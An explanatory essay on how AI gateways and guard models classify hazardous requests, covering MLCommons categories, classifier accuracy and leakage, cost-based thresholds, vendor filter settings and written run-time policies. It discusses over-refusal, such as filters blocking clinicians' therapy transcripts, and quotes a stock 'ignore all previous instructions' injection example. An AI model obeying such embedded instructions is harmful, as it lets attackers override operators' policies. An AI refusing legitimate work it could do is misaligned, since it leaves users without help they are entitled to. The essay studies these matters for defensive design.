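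The guidance for labellers also contains exceptions that a short category name cannot convey. An answer may repeat common knowledge about a crime if the user shows no malicious intent, but it must not assemble public facts into a plan of action. A bank robber in a story may urge his accomplice on, but the assistant must not encourage the user to rob a bank. Two detectors can share all 12 category names and still disagree about many requests if their developers handled such cases differently.

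### What the benchmark can show about a router

An operator can submit a router and its gates to MLCommons for testing together, but MLCommons does not test gates on their own. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as everything between the prompt and the answer, which may include several models and any safety filters. If a change to any part affects how the system produces answers, the result counts as a new system, so the grade no longer applies after an operator changes a routing rule or threshold.

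The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each category. To receive the top grade, "Excellent", a system must give violating answers to fewer than 0.1% of them, or at most 11. The other grades compare the system with a reference based on the safest small, openly available models that MLCommons tested. A system graded "Good", for instance, gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference.

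These grades do not measure how often a gate blocks harmless requests. The prompts represent malicious or vulnerable users, and MLCommons does not score the usefulness of the answers, so a gate that refused every request would earn the top grade. An operator who used these grades alone to set a gate's threshold would have no reason to stop lowering it. Anyone using the list to tune a gate also needs a set of harmless requests for each category, such as questions from toxicologists or novelists.

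A shared list can also make a test circular. In the official test, a group of language models judges the answers, and MLCommons keeps the models secret so that developers can't use them as a gate and get a perfect score. But its free demonstration test uses Llama Guard as the judge. If an operator's output gate is also Llama Guard, the gate will already have removed most of the answers the judge would flag. The system will score well regardless of how many harmful answers Llama Guard misses.

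### How Llama Guard adopted and extended the list

AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes how MLCommons used Llama Guard to judge answers in the first version of the benchmark, with its categories adapted to the MLCommons list. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and checks both text and images. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, the codes of the categories involved.

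Meta bases Llama Guard 4's 14 categories on the MLCommons list. It added one for attempts to abuse a code interpreter (a tool that lets a model run programs), because a chatbot with tools can do damage that the MLCommons definitions do not cover. Llama Guard 4 also has a separate category for elections, which MLCommons includes under specialised advice. Without the code interpreter category, Llama Guard 4 has 13 categories, as many as version 0.5 of the MLCommons list, so Meta may have kept an older division that MLCommons later changed.

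The two organisations' rules on elections differ in substance. Under the MLCommons standard, an answer about when and where to vote needs a disclaimer, and labellers do not consider whether the information is true. Under Meta's definition, such an answer violates the policy if it is wrong. An answer that gives the correct polling hours without a disclaimer therefore fails the MLCommons standard but passes Meta's. If the answer gives the wrong date with a suitable disclaimer, it fails only Meta's.

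Other definitions differ too. MLCommons accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, but Meta's definition of specialised advice has no such exception. Meta also counts prostitution among sex-related crimes, whereas MLCommons does not mention it in its examples. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and it recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter most. The shared names still save work, because an operator can roughly match the two lists and then check the differences. But a policy written for one list may not work with a detector trained on the other.

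### A two-stage classifier for the router

The developers of vLLM Semantic Router have built small classifiers that follow the list. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* describes a design in which a first classifier labels every incoming request safe or unsafe. A second classifier assigns each request labeled unsafe to one of nine hazards, and the operator can set a different response for each hazard. Requests labeled safe skip the second classifier, which is meant to keep delays small for ordinary traffic.

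The team has published the classifiers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Each is a version of mmBERT, a multilingual encoder from the BERT family. The team adapted it with LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. LLM Semantic Router's *MLCommons AI Safety Classifier* reports that training one first-stage classifier involved 2.15% of the parameters and took about four minutes on a single processor.

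The second-stage model, LLM Semantic Router's *mmBERT Safety Classifier*, was trained on 12,614 examples and has a reported accuracy of 91.5% over nine classes. Most of the data came from Aegis 2.0, a dataset that NVIDIA researchers labelled with their own categories, so the router's developers had to translate those labels into the nine classes. They also added 110 examples of underrepresented problems, such as hacking, vaccine misinformation and the sexual exploitation of children.

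The classes in the original data differ greatly in size:

| Class | Original examples | Approximate copies of each after balancing to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 7,184 | fewer than 1 (some left out) |
| Hate | 3,503 | fewer than 1 (some left out) |
| Sex crimes and sexual content | 2,537 | fewer than 1 (some left out) |
| Privacy | 1,395 | 1.4 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 1,148 | 1.7 |
| Weapons | 707 | 2.8 |
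| Misinformation | 707 | 2.8 |
| Specialised advice | 527 | 3.8 |
| Self-harm | 456 | 4.4 |

A classifier trained on the raw data could score fairly well by predicting "violent crimes" in unclear cases. To prevent this, the developers balanced the classes at about 2,000 examples each by repeating examples from the smaller classes. The balanced dataset had about 18,000 rows but only about 11,000 different texts.

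### Why the 91.5% may be too high

Repeating examples is a common technique, but developers normally set test data aside before they copy anything. If they copy first and then split the rows at random, the same text can end up in both the training and test data, and the classifier's test score then includes correct answers on texts it has already seen.

The published counts suggest that this happened. Nine classes of 2,000 examples make 18,000. The 12,614 training examples are almost exactly 70% of that total, and the 2,700 validation examples are 15%. If the developers had divided the data first and then raised each class in the training portion to 2,000, they would have had about 18,000 training examples.

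The scores fit the same explanation. F1 combines recall with the share of the classifier's labels for a class that are correct. The model card reports 91.3% for both the plain average of F1 across classes and the average weighted by class size. The two averages always agree when the test classes are equally large. In data with the original proportions, where violent crimes make up 40% of the examples, they would agree only by coincidence or if the classifier did about equally well on every class.

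The effect would be largest for the smallest class. Suppose a self-harm text appears four times among the 18,000 rows, and each row has a 70% chance of going into the training data. If one copy is in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. With five copies, it is about 99%. The self-harm score would then measure performance almost only on texts that were also in the training data. The score for violent crimes would be largely unaffected, because that class needed no copies.

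This is an inference. The model card does not specify when the developers made the copies, and they could have kept all copies of a text on the same side of the split. But the project has made a related mistake before. In March 2026, vLLM Semantic Router's *bug: default domain classifier underperforms on unseen data* reported that the developers had tested the router's subject classifier on its own training questions. Accuracy was about 82% on those questions, 78.2% on 14,042 new ones, and 60.0% on a separate set in the casual style of real users. An operator should treat the 91.5% as an upper estimate until someone tests the hazard classifier on new requests.

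### What the first stage misses

Even an accurate second stage can classify only the requests that the first stage passes to it. LLM Semantic Router claims "high recall" for the first stage of this pair but publishes only its accuracy and F1, both 84.9%. The similar first-stage classifier named after MLCommons has a published recall of 86.1% and a false positive rate of 13.1%, which can be used to estimate how many unsafe requests never reach the second stage.

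Of every 100 unsafe requests, the first stage catches about 86 and labels the other 14 safe, so no hazard rule can apply to those 14. If the second stage is right 91.5% of the time, about 79 of the 86 get the correct category. The two stages together therefore identify the hazard in about 79% of unsafe requests, and a perfect second stage would raise this only to about 86%.

The first stage also sends about 1,297 of the 9,900 safe requests to the second. None of the nine classes is for harmless text, so each of these requests gets a hazard label. In this example, about 94% of the requests labelled as hazards would be harmless. LLM Semantic Router lists safety analytics among the intended uses, but a chart of these labels would mostly show how the classifier sorts false alarms. An operator who blocked every flagged request would refuse about one in eight harmless requests.

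The first stage may also miss more in some categories than its average recall suggests. The developers warn that it may miss subtle misinformation. The Workload-Router-Pool paper suggests recording requests for specialised advice so that they can be audited for compliance, but an ordinary question about the dose of a medicine is not unsafe. If the first stage correctly labels it safe, the second stage never runs and the audit log has no entry. An operator who needs a complete record should detect medical, legal and financial questions separately, for example with the router's subject signal.

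The sample code for both stages cuts off long requests after 512 tokens. A harmful instruction beyond that point would not affect either label unless the operator split the request into pieces and checked each one.

### When categories merge or overlap

The second stage puts three MLCommons categories into one class: sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content. A publisher of adult fiction might want to allow legal erotica but block everything that sexualises children. It cannot do this with the classifier, because both get the same label. It has to either block the legal erotica its business depends on or give up the classifier's protection against child abuse material.

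An operator who can allow or block each of the three categories separately has eight possible policies. The merged class leaves two, allow all or block all. The earlier proof that AND, OR and NOT can express any policy covers only policies that depend on the available signals, so combining signals can't recover the other six. The merged class also groups a hazard that MLCommons lets operators switch off with two that belong to the minimum for everyone.

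The merged class also makes the accuracy figure less informative. The developers added only 20 examples of child sexual exploitation to a class with 2,537 others. A classifier could miss most of the child exploitation examples and still score well on the class if it recognised adult content.

Overlapping hazards cause a separate problem, because the second stage returns only one label. A man might ask for his former wife's new address so that he can attack her, a request that concerns both privacy and violent crime. The classifier's nine scores add up to 1, so the two hazards split the total. Privacy might get 0.48, violent crimes 0.45 and the other seven categories 0.07 combined. The label is then "privacy", and a rule that alerts staff to threats of violence doesn't apply. If the threshold is 0.5, no rule applies. The router's jailbreak classifier has the same weakness.

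A detector that scores each hazard independently could give two hazards high scores for the same text. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard can both list several categories for one text. Under the MLCommons standard, an answer can violate several rules, but the benchmark assigns each prompt to one category and counts any violation under that category. This is reasonable for grading, where the purpose of each prompt is known. The purpose of a request to a router isn't known in advance, so the router needs all the categories that apply.

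### The same codes with different meanings

LLM Semantic Router describes its nine classes as aligned with MLCommons and recommends the classifier for "MLCommons-compliant safety systems", but the classes only partly match the 12 MLCommons categories. The classifier has no class for defamation or intellectual property, so an auditor who relied on the word "compliant" would overlook both gaps. Its misinformation class, which covers conspiracy theories as well as elections, has no MLCommons counterpart.

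The codes are a more immediate danger. Llama Guard 4 and the mmBERT classifier both number their categories with an S, but five of the codes they share refer to unrelated hazards:

| Code | Llama Guard 4 | mmBERT second stage |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Defamation | Weapons |
| S6 | Specialised advice | Self-harm |
| S7 | Privacy | Hate |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Specialised advice |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Privacy |

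Suppose an operator uses Llama Guard and blocks S9 to stop requests about nerve gas, then switches to the mmBERT classifier to save time and keeps the rule. If the rule matches only the code, the router now blocks privacy requests and no longer blocks weapons requests, though nothing in the configuration looks wrong. Ghosh and colleagues identify the categories by name, and Akka's tool uses keys such as "ailuminate:violent_crimes", which include both the list and the category. Rules written this way are much harder to misread.

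NVIDIA's lists add more variants. *Aegis2.0* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, has 12 main categories and nine finer ones, and argues that users with different needs require more detail and flexibility. Nemotron Safety Guard has 23 categories. *Nemotron Content Safety* lists 22 for another NVIDIA model, from S1 for violence to S22 for immoral or unethical content. MLCommons has no equivalent of S22. Even "violence" and "violent crimes" may not cover the same content, since a graphic account of a boxing match is violent but describes no crime.

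An operator can translate labels from a detailed list to a coarser one without loss only if each detailed category fits entirely inside one coarse category. If a detailed category straddles two coarse ones, the operator has to guess, because translation cannot restore a distinction that the detector never made. This limits how far any list can unify existing products, and companies that helped write the MLCommons standard have kept their own lists. Ghosh, the first author of the AILuminate paper, works at NVIDIA.

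Because the definitions are public, anyone can still compare the nine mmBERT classes with the 12 MLCommons categories and see what is missing. The list is most useful to operators for checking a detector with sample requests for every category their policy mentions. It is less reliable as a guarantee that detectors are interchangeable. NVIDIA also offers a model, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, that applies a safety policy written by the customer instead of fixed categories.

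## Turning categories into actions, and the case for policies written at run time

A hazard label has no effect until an operator attaches an action to it. Suppose a bank runs an assistant for customers and staff, and its detector recognises requests for help with weapons and requests for personal financial advice. To enforce a policy on both, the bank has to fill in every row of this table:

| Setting | Weapons | Financial advice |
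|---|---|---|
| Score | Probability that the request seeks help with a weapon | Probability that it seeks advice the assistant may not give |
| Threshold | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Action | Refuse | Refuse and offer an appointment |
| Precedence | First | Second |
| Exceptions by role | None | Licensed advisers |
| Log | Scores and action for every request | Scores and action for every request |
| Appeal | Security team | Compliance team |

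When a request triggers two categories whose actions conflict, the router needs a rule for which takes precedence. It can mask a card number and attach a warning to the same request, but it can't both refuse a request and forward it. If a licensed adviser asks how to fund a nerve gas workshop, the weapons rule has to take precedence, because the adviser's exception covers only financial advice. The log has to include the requests that passed, since any violations the router missed will be among them.

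### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

The bank's two thresholds follow from what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Forwarding the request costs pM on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)F. Refusing is cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed request is relative to a false alarm. If missing a weapons request is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. For financial advice, if the bank considers an unsuitable recommendation as bad as refusing a legitimate question, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

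The bank treats a request with a 3% chance of being harmful differently under the weapons and financial penalties. Under the weapons penalties, forwarding the request carries an average penalty of 2.97 and refusing it 0.97, so the bank refuses it even though it is 97% likely to be innocent. Under the financial penalties, the averages are 0.03 for forwarding and 0.97 for refusing, so the bank forwards it.

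The formula converts a judgement about costs into a threshold, but the operator still has to make that judgement. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from one successful request for help with a weapon, and an operator who chose a ratio of 999 instead of 99 would get a threshold of 0.001.

The threshold also depends on the action. Suppose the bank attaches a disclaimer to financial answers instead of refusing to give them, and the disclaimer prevents the harm. If an unnecessary disclaimer is a tenth as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09.

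Sending doubtful requests to a human reviewer creates two thresholds. If a review costs r and the reviewer is always right, the bank should forward a request when p is below r/M, refuse it when p is above 1 − r/F, and send it to the reviewer in between. With a review cost of 0.2 and both error costs at 1, the reviewer gets financial requests with p between 0.2 and 0.8. With the weapons costs, the range widens to about 0.002 to 0.8 because the cost of a miss is so much larger than that of a review. *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes sample code with the same structure, which blocks at a score of 0.8, escalates to a person from 0.4 and only logs lower scores. AWS suggests that a financial service might block at 0.4 and a creative writing tool only at 0.8.

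### Why a raw score may not fit the formula

The formula needs calibrated probabilities. A detector is calibrated if 30% of the requests it scores 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. A detector can rank requests well without being calibrated.

One common cause of the mismatch is the training data. Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only 1% of real requests are. If the detector was calibrated on the training data and nothing else has changed, its scores imply odds that are 99 times too high. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data but 9 to 99 in real traffic, a probability of about 8%. The bank's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 then correspond to raw scores of 0.5 and 0.99. If the bank applied 0.01 to the raw score instead, it would refuse requests with a chance of being harmful as low as about one in 10,000.

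*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that current guard models are also miscalibrated and examined ways to correct them without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted to labelled examples, which an operator may not have for real traffic. Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It estimates the model's bias towards one verdict when the input has no content, then corrects for it.

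Temperature scaling could not fix the bank's detector. With two possible verdicts, dividing the logits by a constant moves other scores towards or away from 0.5 but leaves a score of exactly 0.5 unchanged, and the bank needs that score to become 0.01. The bank would have to correct for the share of harmful requests in its own traffic. Checking the result takes a lot of data, since only about ten of every 1,000 requests with a true probability of 0.01 are harmful.

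Some products report scores that aren't probabilities. AWS's *Score definitions* explains that the severity score in its newer interface measures how strongly the content matches a category, not the model's confidence. A detector might identify a remark as a mild insult with high confidence and give it 0.2, which the cost formula would wrongly treat as a 20% chance. Microsoft also grades severity, and reserves its highest level of hate for material such as propaganda that threatens violence against a group. Operators use a severity threshold to set how bad content must be to count as a violation, and a probability threshold to set how much doubt they will tolerate. A bank with only a severity threshold therefore can't apply the cost formula.

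### What three gateways let an operator set

Cloudflare's AI Gateway, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Bedrock (AWS's service for running models) all document settings for individual categories, but the settings differ:

| | Cloudflare | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 13 hazards, plus prompt injection | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus prompt attacks | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, plus prompt attacks |
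| Threshold | No numeric setting | Severity | Confidence or severity, depending on the interface |
| Actions | Ignore, flag, block | Annotate, block | Detect, block; mask for personal data |
| If several policies exist | One set per gateway | The more specific one replaces the other | All apply, and the strictest wins |

Cloudflare gives operators the most detailed hazard list but the least control over sensitivity. It uses Meta's Llama Guard 3 to detect the hazards and a smaller model to detect prompt injection. The sample configuration in Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails* blocks weapons in prompts and answers, and prompt injection in prompts only. The bank could block weapons and flag specialised advice, but that category also includes medical and legal advice, and a flagged prompt still reaches the model.

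The choice between flagging and blocking also determines what happens when the checker fails. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, when the gateway cannot check a request, it blocks the request if at least one category is set to block, and forwards it if the categories are only set to flag. Setting even one rare hazard to block therefore makes all traffic depend on the checker. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway checks streamed answers and logs the results but never withholds the answers. An operator can also turn the protection off by accident, because updating the gateway's settings without including the guardrails section deletes that section.

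In Azure's gateway, the operator sets a severity threshold from 0 to 7 for each of four categories, and the gateway blocks anything at or above it. The operator can use an expression instead of a fixed number, which could make the threshold depend on the caller's role. By default, the detector returns only the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, so thresholds of 3 and 4 have the same effect and a threshold of 7 never blocks anything.

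AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines the four strengths of Bedrock's standard filters by the detector's confidence. "Low" blocks only content that the detector classifies as harmful with high confidence, and "High" also blocks content that it classifies as harmful with medium or low confidence. In Azure, "high" blocks only the most severe content, so a bank that copied the setting from one product to the other would get nearly the opposite policy.

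Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which filter settings are strict. *Configure content filters* correctly describes filtering at low severity and above as the strictest choice. In a newer overview, Microsoft labels that setting the least restrictive, although the table containing the label describes the same behaviour. In its set-up guide, Microsoft advises operators to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, which would filter less. The vLLM router's documentation contains the same kind of reversal for jailbreak scores. Operators can avoid the confusion by testing a mild example and a severe one after every change.

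### Which policy wins, and who can get an exception

A large organisation usually has several policies in force at once, such as those from the head office, a department and an application. In Azure, a policy named in a single request replaces the one attached to the model, and an agent's policy completely replaces its model's policy. In Microsoft's example, the agent's policy checks user messages and final answers for violence but not tool calls, so the system doesn't check those calls for violence even if the model's policy includes that check.

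Bedrock instead applies the organisation's, the account's and the request's policies together, with the most restrictive control taking precedence, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) reports that this feature became generally available in April. In a third arrangement, API7's gateway runs its checks in order of priority and stops at the first block, according to *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*. That saves work, but the log has no scores from the later checks, so an operator can't tell whether they would have caught the request too.

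Azure's arrangement makes exceptions easy and a guaranteed minimum hard, and Bedrock's does the reverse. If the bank put a ban on financial advice in its organisation-wide Bedrock policy, no lower-level policy could exempt the licensed advisers. The bank would instead have to keep the ban out of the shared policy and attach it to each role it should cover. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that could enforce this by rejecting any request that doesn't use the policy required for the caller.

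Even a shared minimum policy can leave some text unchecked. Applications can tag the parts of an input that Bedrock should check. In a tutorial, AWS advises administrators to ignore these tags so that nobody can exempt text from the shared policy, but the tutorial's sample configuration honours them.

*Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a case that needed a role exception. Licensed clinicians were transcribing therapy sessions with their patients' consent, and the self-harm filter blocked the transcripts. Müller had asked support for an exception and was told the request had been forwarded, but saw no change. Any Azure customer can set the filter to block only high-severity content, but a transcript about suicide may still be blocked. Turning a filter off, or having it only annotate content, requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers"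 can apply, and Microsoft says it is currently impossible to become one.

The clinicians' appeal went from the operator to the vendor. An end user needs a way to appeal to the operator, so the refusal should identify the rule that caused it. Cloudflare's error codes distinguish a blocked prompt from a blocked answer. The gateway of MLflow, an open-source platform for building AI applications, returns the name of the check and the reason for the verdict. These details help an honest user correct or dispute a mistake, but they also help an attacker find wording that passes. In MLflow's sample error, the reason repeats the email address that caused the block, so any log that stores the error also stores the address.

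Operators can find many false alarms before users have to appeal. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends comparing filter strengths on real traffic in detect mode, which records what a filter finds without acting on it. If staff also label a sample of those requests, the bank has the data it needs for calibration.

### Letting the guard model read the policy

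Advocates of written policies think operators need distinctions that better settings for a fixed list of categories can't provide. The clinicians needed a rule that distinguishes a therapist's notes from a request for a method of suicide, and no severity level expresses that. The publisher of adult fiction needed separate categories for legal erotica and the sexual abuse of children, which its classifier merged. Either operator could write its distinction in a sentence, so these advocates think the policy should be text that the guard model reads with each request.

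Four guard models that accept such text differ in how they receive it:

| Model | Developer | Form of the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 or 120 billion parameters | OpenAI | A full document placed before the message | A label in the format the policy requests, after reasoning |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, 8 billion | IBM | A criterion placed after the message | Yes or no, with or without reasoning |
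| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | Google | A guideline inserted in a template | A score for a violation |
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | Mistral | A yes-or-no question, with context | A score from 0 to 1 |

Artificial Analysis wrote a full policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. It defines three ways a sensitive topic can come up: a request for help, a harmful depiction and a benign mention. It then lists nine kinds of prohibited content, gives six labelled examples and specifies the output format. One of the examples marks a romantic scene between consenting adults as safe. A children's app could change that label and add a line to the list of prohibited content.

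Granite Guardian takes a shorter text, a paragraph in which the operator describes what should count as a violation, and answers yes if the message meets that description. ShieldGemma also takes a short guideline, but researchers disagree about whether it belongs in this group. Artificial Analysis includes it among the models designed to take a policy at run time, whereas *LPG* (2026), which presents a competing guard model, classes the smaller ShieldGemma-2B as a static model that cannot adapt to custom policies. They may disagree about what counts as adapting. Google advertises ShieldGemma for four categories, and although its template accepts any guideline, the model may not apply an unfamiliar one correctly.

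Shieldstral works differently because it never writes out its reasoning. Mistral's documentation, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, divides the input into an instruction, a question and the text to judge. The instruction describes the setting and how strict to be, and the question might be "Does this content promote physical violence?" The model reads everything once and produces a probability for each possible next token. The operator's software then calculates

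score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the score is 0.75. The operator can thus have a written policy and a numerical threshold, though the score still needs calibration before it fits the cost formula.

Mistral recommends one question per call, so a bank with separate thresholds for the 12 MLCommons categories would need 12 calls for every request. It could instead list all 12 in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe, but with a single score it could not tell which category's threshold to apply.

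### Whether the models follow a changed policy

A model can take a policy as input and still judge by the categories it learned in training. The clearest test for this is to change the policy so that the correct verdict changes too. *SingGuard* (2026) does this in both directions, measuring accuracy on normally safe content that the new policy forbids and on normally unsafe content that it permits. It also measures accuracy on content whose status stays the same.

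On newly forbidden content, Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, was right 38% of the time, while SingGuard's guard model, in its slow mode, was right 57% of the time. An operator who added a ban and relied on the better model would still let through more than four in ten of the requests the ban covers. On newly permitted content, SingGuard's model was right 72% of the time and the general model 74%.

The accuracy figures can be converted into the share of content that each model called unsafe, which separates the effect of the policy from a general tendency to approve:

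| | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normally safe content, policy permits it | 6% | 8% |
| Normally safe content, policy forbids it | 38% | 57% |
| Normally unsafe content, policy permits it | 26% | 28% |
| Normally unsafe content, policy forbids it | 52% | 76% |

Forbidding a kind of content raised the general model's rate of unsafe verdicts by 26 to 32 percentage points and SingGuard's by about 48. These differences are approximate, since the four groups may contain different examples. The policy text evidently affected both models' verdicts, and the specialised training increased its effect. *SingGuard* attributes the general models' errors to their falling back on the categories they learned in training. That can't explain all the errors, because Qwen3-VL-8B also missed 48% of the content that was unsafe under both the usual categories and the new policy, so it seems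 to be lenient in general.

For 30% of the unsafe examples in one dataset, *LPG* removes every rule that the example breaks, so the right answer becomes "safe". This tests whether a guard can follow a looser policy, but not whether it can enforce a new ban, and a guard that approved everything would pass every altered example. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image guards on pairs in which the image stays the same but a change of policy reverses the correct verdict. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice, so it gets one wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* also tests guards on policy definitions that the developers kept out of training, which is closer to what happens when an operator writes a new rule.

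*AdaGuard* (2026) requires the guard to name the broken rule as well as give a verdict. This is harder, but a gateway needs the rule's name to select an action and explain it in an appeal. On 1,000 examples, each with its own policy, its model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the other locally run models in both verdicts and rule names. It also still performed well with long policies, although these were tested on different examples from the short ones. *AdaGuard* cautions that its results on a second set of user-defined rules do not establish that the skill transfers to new rules without training.

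Evidence of this kind is thinner for the four models in the earlier table. Artificial Analysis gave each model that accepts a policy a single text and used it unchanged on every dataset. It says future benchmarks should test whether models can follow a policy given at run time. Mistral's published results compare Shieldstral with other guards on standard benchmarks. These results show that the models can apply a broad, conventional policy, but that is the kind an operator least needs to write out.

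### Written policies against fixed lists

The strongest practical argument for written policies is quick revision. When a new scam appears, the bank can add a sentence that takes effect on the next request. Defenders of fixed lists can reply that training is no longer slow. The vLLM router's developers trained a safety classifier in about four minutes, and Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* lets an operator train custom categories by supplying examples. Collecting and labelling the examples is the slow part. A bank that edits a written policy also needs labelled examples to know whether the edit worked, but it can apply the rule first and test it later. That is an advantage during an active fraud, though it also lets an untested rule reach every customer.

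Written policies slow the model down, since it has to process the policy along with each request and may then write out its reasoning. It is uncertain how much that reasoning improves accuracy. SingGuard's fast mode averaged 72.0% on the changed-policy test, only about two points below its slow mode. *DynaGuard* (2025), an earlier guard model for user-defined policies, reports that its 8-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini even without written reasoning. In Mistral's own figures, Shieldstral has a higher F1 than the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning effort on four of five benchmarks for prompts, but on only two of six for answers.

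The policy's wording is a harder problem. With Shieldstral, the bank can change the strictness by writing "lenient" instead of "strict" or by moving the threshold. Changing the wording may shift the scores that the threshold is applied to, so any edit to the policy can undo the calibration. With a model that returns only a label, the bank could tell the guard to refuse weapons requests even when harm is unlikely, but nothing ties "unlikely" to a probability of 0.01. The guard also reads the attacker's message alongside the policy, which is why Artificial Analysis told gpt-oss-safeguard never to follow instructions inside the message.

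Results also become harder to compare, because a score then measures a model and a policy together. The three policies that Artificial Analysis wrote for its comparison differ in substance. The one for Granite Guardian prohibits jailbreak attempts, but those for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma do not mention them. A prompt that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and write a limerick about cheese arguably violates only the Granite Guardian policy. If Granite Guardian flagged it and the other two did not, all three could be applying their policies correctly.

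An operator can recover some comparability by using the MLCommons definitions as the base text and listing its own exceptions separately. An auditor could then run standard prompts on the unchanged categories and write new tests only for the exceptions. The operator should also store each version of the text with its effective date. Bedrock assigns fixed version numbers to its stored policies. In its newer interface, the application chooses the checks and thresholds for each call, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents the absence of versions as an advantage. An operator that uses this interface, or a written policy, needs to keep its own record of versions to explain an old refusal.

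## The case for switching models instead of refusing

Under most of the policies described so far, the router either forwards a request or refuses it. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that a router should often pass a flagged request to another model instead. A person who writes about suicide then gets a reply rather than a fixed refusal, and a programmer whose harmless question resembles an attack still gets help with the code.

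OpenAI and Anthropic switch models for two reasons. The first is to give a better answer to a user who is at risk. When a message suggests distress, OpenAI sends it to a more careful model. The second is to protect other people. Both companies have sent requests about hacking to a less capable model, and Anthropic does the same with some biology requests. The aim is an answer that helps an honest user but is of little use to an attacker.

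A router that sent every flagged request to the same fallback model would get some of these cases wrong. A weaker model may respond badly to a suicidal user, and a model that reasons better may give an attacker more help, so the router has to identify the hazard before it can choose the right model.

### When switching costs less than refusing

The bank's weapons threshold shows why a less capable model can be better than a refusal. Refusing a harmless request cost 1 and forwarding a harmful one cost 99, so the bank refused anything with a probability of harm above 0.01. Suppose a weaker model gives honest users a slightly worse answer, at a cost of 0.2, and gives attackers much less help, at a cost of 4. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the average costs are:

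- forwarding to the strong model: 99p
- switching to the weaker model: 4p + 0.2(1 − p)
- refusing: 1 − p

Switching has a lower expected loss than forwarding when p is above 0.2/95.2, or about 0.2%, and a lower expected loss than refusing when p is below 0.8/4.8, or about 17%. Above 17%, refusing is better. An operator with a good fallback can therefore flag requests at about a fifth of the probability that would justify refusing them instead of forwarding them.

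The upper limit depends on what the attacker could do without the switch. If the weaker model is already on public sale, an attacker can ask it the same question directly, so the harm added by switching falls from 4 to 0. Switching is then better than refusing at any probability of attack below 100%. This argument assumes that the person asking is the attacker, which isn't always true.

The tradeoff is different for a distressed user, because switching to the more careful model should reduce the harm without withholding anything. The main downside of a false alarm is that the company has overruled the user's choice of model.

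### Distress messages in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the distress routing on 2 September. ChatGPT had recently gained a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It said reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better in its tests. It had trained them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering.

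Later that month, the change drew what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called "strong reactions" over conversations with GPT-4o, an older model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley explained that the router works message by message and that a switch is temporary. If someone uses GPT-4o to plan a funeral, a question about caterers stays with GPT-4o, a message about not wanting to go on may go to another model, and the next question about flowers returns to GPT-4o.

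Switching models one message at a time keeps the intervention short, but it also changes who seems to be speaking in the middle of a painful conversation. An adult may have chosen GPT-4o for its manner, and the router overrides that choice just when it matters most to them. Turley compared the practice to sending hard questions to a reasoning model and said the goal was always to give answers in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The comparison only partly answers the charge of paternalism, because a grieving user may not want a more careful answer in the way that someone with a hard mathematics problem wants a more accurate one. Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so a user who didn't think to ask might never learn of the switch.

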